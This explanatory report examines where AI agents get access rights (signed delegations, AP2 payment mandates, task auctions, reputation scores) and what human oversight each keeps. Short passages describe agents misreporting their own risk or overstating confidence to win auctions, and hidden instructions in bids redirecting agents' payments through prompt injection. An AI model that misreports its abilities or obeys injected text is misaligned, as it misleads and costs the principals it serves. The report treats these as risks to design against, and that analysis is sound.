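# Markets, reputation scores and tokens as sources of AI agents' access rights, and what human oversight would be lost

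## Where an AI agent's permissions come from

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling online services or making payments, with limited supervision. For most useful work it needs access to accounts, data or money, but it has none of its own. Usually, a person or organisation that already has access passes some of it on to the agent. Researchers and companies have also built or proposed arrangements without this step, in which an agent gains access by winning a task at auction, earning a high enough score for its past work, or holding a digital token that a program accepts. Whether such access can replace a grant from a person depends on a few concepts from computer security and the law of agency, most of them older than AI agents.

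A small firm might use an AI agent to reconcile its supplier invoices, which means comparing each invoice with the firm's own books and paying it if the two agree. The agent needs access rights, which are permissions that a system enforces, to read the firm's ledger and to pay invoices of up to $500. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A resource owner is whoever controls the account, data, service or money that the agent needs to use. The firm is the resource owner for the ledger. Payments also depend on the bank, which runs the payment service and can refuse an order.

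Authentication confirms who or what is asking, and authorization determines what the asker may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme for agents on this distinction. A credential is the proof an agent presents, such as a password, a key or a signed certificate. Its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, so "read the ledger" is a narrower scope than "use the accounting program".

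Actual practice is cruder than this vocabulary suggests. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, strings of characters that open a service to anyone who presents them, and the rest let agents use credentials made for humans. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, describes the same habit among individuals, who give agents their own logins. If the firm's owner gives the agent her banking password, the bank authenticates the owner and does not know that an agent is logging in or that she meant to limit it to $500.

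Where a spending limit is enforced matters as much as its size. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. A user could paste card details into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget then holds only as long as the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. They prefer a booking service that stores the card and enforces the limit itself. Even an enforced limit must be drafted carefully. A limit of $500 per invoice allows a hundred payments of $499, or $49,900 in all. To prevent this, the protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* (2026), which checks an agent's authority against its organisation's own records, tests each transaction against a total limit as well as a single-payment limit.

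Agents also pass work on. The reconciliation agent might hire a second agent to read scanned invoices, and the second might call a third. This is a delegation chain, and the first grant in it, here the firm's, is the root of authority from which all the later ones derive. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, writes the rule for such chains as a containment:

$$\mathcal{B}_{j} \subseteq \mathcal{B}_{i \to j}$$

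Agent $j$ may do only what $i$ granted it permission to do. Authority can shrink along the chain but cannot grow, so the agent that reads scans may receive a view of the ledger but can never get a payment limit of $1,000. This rule is harder to check than to state. Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a request back to the person at the start of the chain.

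### Delegation and admission

Every access decision involves two questions: whom the agent is acting for (delegation) and whether the resource owner will let it in (admission). People easily confuse the two because in the simplest case one party answers both. When a firm lets its own agent read its own ledger, delegation and admission happen in the same act.

The bank can refuse the agent even if the firm has signed a valid delegation, perhaps because the bank accepts no automated payment orders. A service can also admit an agent without being able to identify anyone it acts for. Public websites routinely admit visitors of all kinds this way, usually without harm. Doing so is more serious with $500 payments, because the bank would be moving a customer's money on instructions from a program that the customer may never have heard of.

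In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that an agent's work needs a fresh authorization decision at every boundary between parties who trust different things, because a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. One system they cover, SAGA, separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of what the caller then requests. Otsuka and colleagues describe a "Triangle of Trust" in which user and agent, agent and service, and user and service must each establish trust separately. An agent then cannot access a service just because its user has an account there, since the service must have verified the agent itself.

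*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a design that involves both questions. A user, Alice, has three agents, and an authorization server sorts agents into groups of high, medium and low trust. Alice asks the server to give one of her agents access to a website. Her request establishes that the agent acts for her, while its trust group affects whether that kind of agent may use that kind of site. The two aren't interchangeable, because even a high-trust agent shouldn't enter Alice's account unless she chose it, and choosing a low-trust agent doesn't make it reliable.

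The three alternative sources of access are goal markets, reputation thresholds and token rules. In a goal market, somebody posts a task, agents compete for it, and the winner gets the access the task requires. Under a reputation threshold, any agent whose score from past feedback exceeds a set value gets access. Under a token rule, an agent gets access by holding a token that a smart contract recognises.

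A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies and extend by agreed rules. Each new batch of entries carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the batch before it, so nobody can change an old entry without the other computers detecting it. The smart contract executes its rules automatically when somebody calls it, and it can hold money and pay it out once its conditions are met, without a person handling the payment. The caller sends a message signed with a cryptographic key. The program can check the key against the records on the chain, but it cannot find out on its own who holds the key or for whom that holder acts.

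"Goal market" has no settled definition in the research literature, which uses several related names. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed in which agents post tasks and submit sealed bids for them, calls its subject a "cognitive labor market". *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes an auction platform modelled on the exchanges that sell online advertising space. "Goal market" is a convenient label for any task auction in which the winner also gains access, but an auction can award the work while access is controlled separately. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), for example, a proposal for an economy of agents, agents bid for tasks with a deposit at stake, while a separate set of contracts enforces the list of tools that each agent may use.

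Markets, scores and tokens are best suited to deciding which agents to admit, because each ranks or filters agents. An auction picks the agent that offers the best terms, a score predicts which agents will behave, and a machine can instantly check whether an agent holds a token. None of these identifies a principal. The economic model in *MarketBench* (2026) starts with a principal, who gains a value $v$ if somebody completes a task, and only then does the market find the cheapest agent that correctly predicts it can do the job. In *Diagon*, similarly, the finished work goes back to the principal of the agent that posted the task. So when the invoice firm posts its job on such a market, the posting is the act of delegation, or the nearest thing to one, and the auction selects the agent that will carry it out.

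*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, a public record of how reliably an agent has performed, from trust, a private threshold that the delegator sets for a particular kind of task. On this account, a reputation score is also evidence for someone who has a decision to make. Zhou and Zhang more generally distinguish information that may influence an authorization decision from a source that has the authority to make one. A rating of 97 out of 100 is a good reason for the firm to choose an agent, but the firm still has to make that choice.

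*Economy of Minds* (2026) provides a small-scale counterexample. Its agents bid for control at every step of a task, and the highest eligible bidder acts. An agent profits by leaving the system in a state that later agents will pay well for, so money flows backwards along successful sequences of actions. No principal picks the agent for each move, and the bid alone gives it the right to act. But the bid only buys a turn in an environment whose rules the researchers set. Someone would still have to decide to connect such an auction to a bank account.

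In the law of agency, too, authority normally comes from the principal. The American Law Institute's definition, quoted in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), requires the principal to show assent that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that authority can be express, or courts can infer it from the parties' conduct and circumstances. It can also be ostensible, where the principal's words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A rating platform's score therefore does not seem to bind the firm by itself, since the firm said and did nothing. A firm that told its bank to accept any agent above a certain score would find it much harder to object. Agency of necessity is a narrow exception that does not require the principal's consent, but it is for emergencies,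 and reconciling invoices would not qualify.

### Three degrees of human involvement

People can control an agent's access more or less directly. The most direct way is to approve each action, as when a bookkeeper must confirm a $312 payment that the agent has prepared. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists approval before action as one of three common patterns, alongside review afterwards and a halt when the system detects a risk. Approving every action gives the most control in theory, but a bookkeeper who confirms two hundred payments a day will sooner or later stop reading them. NIST warns of this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one.

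A person can instead sign one broad mandate. The firm might authorise the agent to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, up to $500 each and $10,000 a month, until the end of the year. Nobody reviews each payment in advance, but an identifiable person has set the limits and chosen the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes mixtures of the two arrangements, such as a user specifying beforehand when the agent must come back and ask. Products offer such mixtures as settings. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has three, which *AuthorityLens* (2026) lists as "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". Because the agent's authority can differ so much between settings, *AuthorityLens* measures each configuration separately instead of giving the product a single rating.

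In the most indirect case, a person only writes the rule that grants access. An accounting service might open its clients' ledgers to any agent with a score above 90. The person who wrote that rule didn't choose any particular agent, and may never learn which agents qualified or what they were trying to do. Companies commonly use similar rules internally. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), lists among the relevant standards one that grants access according to the attributes of users and resources. But inside a company, the administrator who writes the rule can usually find out who deployed each agent. The paper limits its project to enterprises for a similar reason, since they have more control over agents and can see more of what they do. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later,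 but an open task market or a public score would bring in those agents.

The usual scales of autonomy measure how far a person intervenes while the agent runs, so they do not capture this third arrangement. On a typical scale, from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A2 takes consequential actions only after human approval, at A3 it acts alone within a "bounded authority envelope", and at A4 it may also delegate to others. The invoice agent would be at A3 whether the firm's owner had set that envelope specifically for it or a service had admitted every agent scoring above 90.

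### Who can take it back

Dias Ferreira offers a test that does separate those two cases. He calls an agent delegated only while a mandate is in force. A mandate is a record that the principal creates by an act of authorization and can revoke, and the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf must originate from it. Without such a record, the agent is autonomous in his sense, wherever its goals came from. A firm that gives an agent a goal and $5,000, and keeps no power to recall either, has made an autonomous agent, because fully transferring the goal ends the delegation. A self-driving car, however skilfully it drives, is delegated because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

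An agent's owner may not be the party that authorizes it to act. A software vendor may run the invoice agent on its own machines while the firm holds the mandate. The firm can end the agent's authority to act for it by revoking the mandate, while the vendor can stop the agent from running at all. An agent with no mandate still has an owner who can shut it down, and Dias Ferreira holds that owner responsible for it.

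Dias Ferreira's paper is theoretical, and other writers use "delegated" differently. South and colleagues ask whether a third party receiving a request can verify that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. A signed, year-long credential might pass all of those checks until it expired, but if nobody could cancel it, it would fail Dias Ferreira's test from the start. An oral instruction that the firm can withdraw at any moment would pass his test but fail the verification checks. For payments, the firm plausibly needs permissions that are both verifiable and revocable, since the bank has to know whom the agent represents and the firm has to be able to change its mind.

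Under this test, the accounting service's rule fairly clearly gives it power only over admission. The service can raise the threshold from 90 to 95, and agents below the new threshold lose their access. But the rule is not a mandate under Dias Ferreira's definition, because the service never used it to assign any agent a task on its behalf. An agent that loses access keeps whatever goal it had and can look for another ledger.

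## What a signed delegation does

A signed delegation is a record in which an identified principal gives an agent stated powers within stated limits. The signer's device signs the record digitally with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key approved that exact text. If somebody later changes a $500 limit to $5,000, the verification fails.

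South and colleagues proposed such a record for AI agents in January 2025, building on two widely used web standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise one service to use data that another service holds. For example, a user can let a calendar application read their itinerary from an airline. The access can continue after the user goes offline. OpenID Connect adds a token that carries information about who the user is.

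### Three linked tokens

In the invoice example, the firm's owner would begin by logging in to an OpenID provider, a service that vouches for people's identities to other services. She would then register the invoice agent with the same provider, so that a bank could look up an agent it had never dealt with. A vendor's software could do this in the background when it creates the agent. Finally, she would issue a token authorising the agent to act for her. The bank would have three tokens to examine:

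- The user's ID token describes the owner, and an ordinary login already produces one.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may contain only a unique identifier, or also documentation of what the agent can and cannot do.
- The delegation token, which the owner signs, ties the other two together. It contains a reference to each, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data). It also lists the agent's permissions and gives an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation.

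Because of these references, nobody can move the owner's delegation to a different agent. Before paying an invoice, the bank would confirm that a provider it trusts issued the owner's ID token, that the agent's token is genuine, and that the owner signed the delegation token, which must refer to the other two. It would then check that the delegation is still in force and covers the payment.

The agent's token matters even when nobody acts dishonestly. South and colleagues describe a physician's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent reads only text, so it produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat. With information about this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

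Writing the permissions is harder than signing them. A bank's computer cannot enforce "Pay what we owe", which describes a task, but it can enforce "Make payments from the operating account, up to $500 each", which describes a resource and a limit. South and colleagues therefore want resource limits, written in a formal language, as the foundation. A language model would translate the user's plain instructions into those rules, and the user would review and correct them before they took effect. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work, so for now the scheme depends on the user reading the rules before approving them.

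### What has changed in OAuth and OpenID

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al.), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, describes the state of the standards in October 2025. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, had no authentication in its first design. Its developers have since adopted OAuth 2.1, which requires stronger protection against intercepted login codes. But MCP also let any client program register itself automatically, which produced large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or organisation. An agent can therefore hold a valid OAuth credential that doesn't identify anyone.

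Many services currently log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own, so an auditor who finds an odd $480 payment can't tell which of the two ordered it. The whitepaper's remedy is an on-behalf-of token, which identifies the user and the agent in separate fields so that the auditor can tell. An OAuth proposal specifically for agents follows this pattern. Like the January 2025 scheme from South and colleagues, it separates the user from the agent, but it differs in who vouches for the user's consent. South and colleagues had the user sign the delegation token herself, whereas in ordinary OAuth an authorization server issues the token after she clicks "allow", so the bank relies on the server for confirmation that she agreed.

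Another extension, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), handles approvals that come up later. It lets an agent send a request to the user's phone and carry on with other work until she answers. If an $820 invoice arrived, the agent could ask about it and continue paying the smaller ones. The request can describe the action, in case she set the task days earlier and has forgotten the details.

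These tools work best inside one organisation, where a single login system covers both staff and agents. *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), the OpenID Foundation's announcement of the whitepaper, says existing standards can already secure many such agents. The foundation expects those standards to work less well once agents start their own sub-agents and work across organisational boundaries. Microsoft, Okta and other vendors have begun selling identity systems for agents, but South's whitepaper reports that these systems interoperate poorly.

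### Signed mandates for purchases

Payment systems have a more specific gap because they were designed for a person to press "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill it. AP2 uses mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised. An early description included an "Intent Mandate" for the conditions of a purchase and a "Cart Mandate" for the exact items. The first version's feature list covered purchases made with the person present. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, meaning it sets conditions, or closed, meaning it covers one finished purchase.

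Suppose a user wants to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price falls below $100, which is one of AP2's examples. The agent repeats the task back to her and drafts two open mandates, which a "trusted surface", such as a wallet application, displays. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this surface to run on deterministic code without a language model. If a model could alter the display, she might approve terms she had never seen. She confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the application signs the mandates with her key, after which she can leave. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

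When the price drops, the merchant signs a checkout that states the item and the price. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key, and hashes tie them to the merchant's checkout and to the open mandates. It sends the checkout mandates to the merchant and the payment mandates to the credential provider, the wallet or bank that holds her card details. Both compare the purchase with the conditions she signed. A $104 pair fails the check whatever reasons the agent gives. If the merchant cannot tell whether an item meets her conditions, it can return an error so that she has to approve the purchase herself. If both checks pass, the sale goes through, and the merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

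AP2 requires this checking because it assumes that prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack a model, cannot be prevented. It also treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The mandate limits how much a hijacked agent can spend and where. It doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well, so the agent could still buy an ugly pair for $99 if the conditions allowed it.

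Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, where working groups will continue to standardise it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) adds the mandates as an extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents. Once a shop and an agent have agreed to use the extension, both must follow the mandate procedure for the rest of the session. The extension's inclusion in the specification does not show how many purchases people make this way.

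### The invoice mandate, field by field

The table shows the invoice firm's broad mandate, which covers invoices that match a purchase order, as a version 0.2 open payment mandate for November 2026. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The owner's key | Links the grant to her |
| Agent's public key | The invoice agent's key | Stops other agents from using the mandate |
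| Allowed payees | 14 approved suppliers | Blocks payments to anyone else |
| Amount range | 0 to 50000, US dollars, in cents | Caps each payment at $500 |
| Recurrence | On demand, at most 60 times | Lets the agent reuse the mandate |
| Budget | $10,000 | Caps the total |
| Payment instrument | The operating account | Keeps the firm's savings out of reach |
| Execution date | 1 to 30 November | Blocks payments dated outside the month |
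| Expiry | End of 30 November | Ends the mandate even if nobody remembers it |

The budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so the firm would need a new mandate every month to set a monthly limit. Setting the recurrence to "monthly" would not help, because it would space the payments a month apart. The units for amounts are also ambiguous, because the documentation defines the amount range in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example of a maximum. A bank that read the firm's 50000 as dollars would allow a single payment of $50,000 instead of $500, unless it also checked the budget.

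The larger omission is a standard condition that checks payments against purchase orders. AP2's checkout mandate can list acceptable products and quantities, but the standard rule does not let one open checkout mandate cover several purchases. Developers can add a purchase-order condition if they define its format and how to check it, but the bank, or someone it trusts, would presumably need to see the firm's purchase orders. Without such a condition, only the agent judges whether an invoice is genuine, and a duplicate invoice from an approved supplier would pass every check in the table. AP2 also does not currently cover delegation between agents, so an agent could not yet pass the mandate to another agent it hires.

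An agent can also exceed its budget when two payments are checked at the same time. Suppose it has spent $9,800 of a $10,000 budget and two invoices for $150 arrive together. Either payment alone would bring the total to $9,950, but both would bring it to $10,100. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to issue overlapping mandates, and payment companies may reject them. *Provable Authority*, a white paper by ChainIT, which sells an authorisation system, instead describes a system that reserves the money for each payment before authorising it, so only $50 is available when the second request is checked.

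ChainIT's version of the grant has fields that organisations in particular need: the purpose, the classes of transaction, the point at which a person must approve, whether the agent may delegate further, and the conditions for revocation. It also refers to a versioned record of who may act for the organisation. The owner's authority is obvious in a small firm, but in a larger one a finance director might sign the mandate on Monday and lose her authority on Wednesday. Her signature would still be mathematically valid on Thursday, so the bank has to look up her current authority as well.

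### What the signature supplies

Cryptography shows only that a certain key approved a certain text. The rest comes from the contents of the text and from whoever vouches that the key belongs to a particular person. Taken together, they give the bank and the firm six things:

- An identified principal. The bank can trace a payment past the agent to the owner, although the link is only as strong as the login behind her key. South and colleagues would accept an email account in some cases.
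- Evidence of consent. The owner, or someone using her device and credentials, approved these terms on a screen that the agent did not control.
- A stated purpose and scope. The bank can reject a payment outside the scope without asking what the owner meant.
- An expiry date. AP2 recommends the shortest period that still allows the agent to finish.
- Someone able to revoke. The person who signed is the natural person to cancel the mandate, provided that banks and merchants learn of the cancellation in time.
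- A record for audit. In a dispute, an investigator can match the mandates to the checkout and the receipts and reconstruct what each party saw.

A program could attach a scope, an expiry date and a log to access that an agent won at auction or earned with a high score, without a human signer. The principal, her consent and her power to revoke are harder to replace, because all three require a person for whom the agent acts. Consent is the weakest of the three, since a flawless record can show that she approved a delegation she didn't read carefully.

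### How carefully people approve

South's whitepaper gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. That instruction could lead to hundreds of requests within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. Asking the user to approve each one would cause consent fatigue, and the whitepaper warns that reflexive approvals make the system less secure as well as more annoying. It recommends setting rules in advance for routine actions and sending a request to the user's phone when something looks unusual.

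The most detailed figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command on a programmer's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic published the figures to justify making an automated checker the default, so it had a reason to present manual approval unfavourably.

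A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since an attentive programmer should approve 97 of every 100 commands if 97 are harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because it replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so the figures may exaggerate how careless people are with their own systems. The artificial environment is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, which is what consent fatigue would produce.

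People seem more likely to use automatic approval as they gain experience with the tool. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, drawing on earlier Anthropic research, gives an approval rate of 93%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. They may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* emphasises that experienced users interrupt it more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. Many of these users may have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching them as they happen. That is reasonable for code that a programmer can restore, but riskier for a bank transfer that may be impossible to reverse.

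These numbers all describe people using one company's coding tool, and a bookkeeper approving payments might behave differently. They do suggest that the form of the request matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste more than concern about safety. Still, an open mandate resembles a plan because the owner considers it once and it governs many later payments. This is an argument for asking her to sign a mandate each month rather than approve each invoice.

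People can be careless with standing permissions too. Anthropic found that nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of those rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. The equivalent for the invoice firm would be a mandate with no list of payees and a budget of $1 million. The mandate would pass every signature check and the bank would enforce its limits, but they would be too loose to protect the firm.

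### What remains of a careless signature

Defenders of signatures can reply that even a careless signature identifies a responsible person. If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent bill, the bank knows whom to call, the firm knows whose mandate to withdraw, and an investigator can establish which terms the owner approved, whether or not she read them. None of this is possible with an anonymous agent, even one with an excellent score. The bank will also enforce the mandate's limits, so it will refuse a $600 payment under a $500 limit even if the owner approved the mandate without reading it.

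This reply seems right about attribution, but it depends on whose key made the signature. AP2 also permits a "Trusted Agent Provider" model, in which the agent's vendor obtains the user's consent and signs the mandate with its own key. Banks and merchants can then rely on a vendor they already trust, without a separate credential for each user. But they can directly verify only the vendor's signature. If the user says she never agreed to the mandate, the bank has to ask the vendor for its records, and the vendor would be giving evidence about its own conduct.

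Being able to identify who approved a payment is also a weaker safeguard than having someone who could have stopped it. A signature identifies the bookkeeper who approved a fraudulent invoice as her two-hundredth prompt of the day, but if her attention fell as the testers' did, she had perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of catching the fraud. An owner who signs one mandate a month, with 14 named suppliers and a $10,000 budget, is much more likely to know what she is agreeing to.

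## Task auctions as a source of access

The owner of the invoice firm chose her agent before she signed its mandate, but she could instead let an auction choose. She would announce the job, such as reconciling 200 invoices, and the access it requires, such as reading the ledger and paying up to $500 per invoice. Agents would bid a price, perhaps with a plan or an estimate of their chance of success, and a rule known in advance would pick the winner. Winning would give the agent the credentials for the job, which would expire when it delivered the work or missed its deadline.

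Releasing the credentials takes some preparation, because the owner signs before she knows which agent will win. She can't leave the field for the agent's public key blank to be filled in later, since any change to the text invalidates her signature. She would more likely sign a mandate in favour of the market's operator, who would then issue a narrower credential to the winner's key. The bank could still trace the payments to her, but she would have chosen only the rule for selecting the agent.

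### From the contract net to agent economies

The computer scientist Reid Smith described most of this procedure in 1980. His Contract Net Protocol distributes work among programs on a network. A program with a task acts as manager and calls for proposals. The others refuse or send a proposal containing the information the manager needs to choose. The manager accepts one proposal and rejects the rest, and the chosen program, called the contractor, reports back when it has finished. A contractor can also split up its task and become the manager of the parts. Smith's programs were parts of a single problem-solving system, so he had little reason to worry that a contractor might lie or misuse the data it received.

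In Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's 1988 papers on agoric computing, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs use money to buy processor time and storage from one another, and prices direct these resources to the programs that can make the best use of them. The design keeps access control alongside payment. A program can call another only if it holds a reference to it, which normally comes from a program that already has one. The holder might share the reference in return for money, but payment alone does not transfer it.

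*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, comes closer to auctioning access itself. Agents would bid on behalf of their users for shared computing power, proprietary datasets, priority in a queue and specialised tools. Every user would start with the same amount of a virtual currency. An agent could bid only with its user's explicit permission, and higher bids might need further approval. The auction follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's model of just distribution. It succeeds if it passes his envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and unspent currency to her own when the auction ends.

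Equal budgets help meet this standard. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and one spends 80 on a dataset while the other spends 80 on computing time. Either could have bought what the other did, so neither has much reason for envy. But this assumes that both agents bid well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more effectively or get more out of what it wins, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to represent them. Each agent needs its user's permission to bid, so every purchase depends on a person's permission, and the auction only determines which user gets the resource.

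### Price and expected harm

The simplest rule for the invoice job would award it to the lowest bidder. That ignores what a bad agent could do with access to the ledger and the bank account. A more careful rule adds the expected harm, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability, to each price. Suppose three agents bid, and the firm would lose $2,000 if the winner made a serious mistake:

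| Agent | Price | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Price plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 5% | $100 | $140 |
| B | $55 | 1% | $20 | $75 |
| C | $70 | 0.2% | $4 | $74 |

The firm would choose A under the lowest-price rule and C under the rule that includes expected harm. C beats B by only a dollar, and B would win if the possible loss were below $1,875, so the firm has to estimate both the size and the probability of the loss with some care.

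The firm also needs estimates of the probabilities. If it relies on the bidders for them, A can report a risk of 1% instead of 5%, which lowers its total to $60 and lets it win under both rules. The firm might not catch the lie for a long time, because an agent with a 5% risk has about a 36% chance of completing 20 such jobs without a loss.

Auction theorists try to remove the incentive to lie. In a second-price version of this auction, the lowest bidder would win but be paid the second-lowest bid, so A would get $55 and no agent would gain by overstating its costs. Rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting are called strategy-proof, and there is some evidence that they help with language models. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules for pairing participants by their stated preferences, and the results were closer to what the designer intended when the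 rules were strategy-proof. Behaviour varied between models, though, and some descriptions of the rules may have been too complicated for the agents to follow.

A second-price auction does not solve the firm's problem, because A is lying about a risk that the firm bears. Making the winner pay for the loss would help more, because each agent would then add its expected liability to its price. The three bids would rise to $140, $75 and $74, and the lowest-price rule would choose C without anyone having to report a risk. This works only if the winner can pay $2,000 and the agents know how likely they are to fail.

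### Whether agents know their own ability

*MarketBench* tested the second condition with six models and 93 software repairs. Before each task, a model estimated its probability of success, $p$. The researchers, Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan, converted that estimate into the price at which the model would expect to break even:

$$b^* = \frac{\text{token cost} + \text{penalty} \times (1 - p)}{p}$$

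The token cost is what the model expects to spend on computing, and the penalty for failure was $2. Each model bid alone against a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. The researchers drew this price at random between $0 and $1.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, but on average Gemini estimated its chance of success at 92.9% and GPT-5.2 at 63.2%. At those averages, the penalty adds about $0.15 to Gemini's price and $1.16 to GPT-5.2's, putting GPT-5.2's price above the highest possible reserve. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Overconfidence was also profitable, since Gemini earned more than any other model even after its penalties. A larger penalty would have made overconfidence more costly.

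Telling the models about their past results made their estimates more accurate but barely changed their average profit, which fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live version, in which the six models bid for 50 tasks. The market solved 23, compared with 27 when a single model assigned the tasks. An earlier run of the same market solved 29, so the four-task gap could easily be chance, and the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either method.

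*Agora* (2026) describes an auction for steps in a reasoning task that replaces each agent's stated confidence with an estimate calibrated on measured performance. It matched or beat comparable ways of assigning work on five main benchmarks. The estimates become less reliable when a task differs from those in the calibration data. The system can then fall back on its strongest agent or require a larger advantage before switching to another bidder. The invoice firm, for example, could presumably learn little from an agent's record on software repairs about how likely that agent is to pay a fraudulent bill.

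### How agents choose and pay

Even when the bids are accurate, somebody has to compare them, and in many proposed markets an agent would do that too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music, and an order that missed any of them was worthless. If the items normally cost $20 in total, the customer valued a complete order at $40. Paying $18 for a complete order therefore gained the customer $22, while paying $18 for an incomplete one lost the full $18.

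When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the agents did worse as the number of results rose from three to a hundred. The customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These models have since been superseded, and newer ones may favor the first proposal less. But if the invoice firm's agent chose the same way, access to the ledger would go to whichever bidder replied fastest. An auction can avoid this by keeping all bids sealed until a deadline and comparing them with ordinary code.

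A bidder can also use the text of its bid to attack the agent choosing between bids. In another test, businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. A bidder for the invoice job could use the same trick in its plan, and if it worked, the bidder would gain access to the firm's accounts as well as a fee.

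Judging the finished work is also a problem. *Diagon* ran 25 agents, built on five models, through 24 rounds of sealed bidding, and repeated each experiment ten times. The agent that posted a task had to pay half of the winning bid, then inspected the result and decided whether to pay the rest. After computing costs, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as agents that did all their own tasks. Yet the posting agents underpaid for 14% of adequate work. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but when work was poor without failing completely, their payments correlated only weakly with its quality (0.16).

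When agents in *Diagon* could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and overall quality and wealth did not improve. Holding an agent's owner responsible requires knowing who the agent is, but this result suggests that the agents selecting bidders should perhaps not see everything an auditor can.

### Grants in Research City

In *Magentic Marketplace* and *Diagon*, winning brought an order or a task, but not access to anyone's accounts. Research City comes closer to an auction for access, because the winners receive computing time that they could not otherwise use. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes it as a population of about ten thousand AI research agents. A few hundred of them are "principal investigators", which belong to labs and propose projects. That term comes from science, and these agents are not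 principals in the sense that the invoice firm's owner is.

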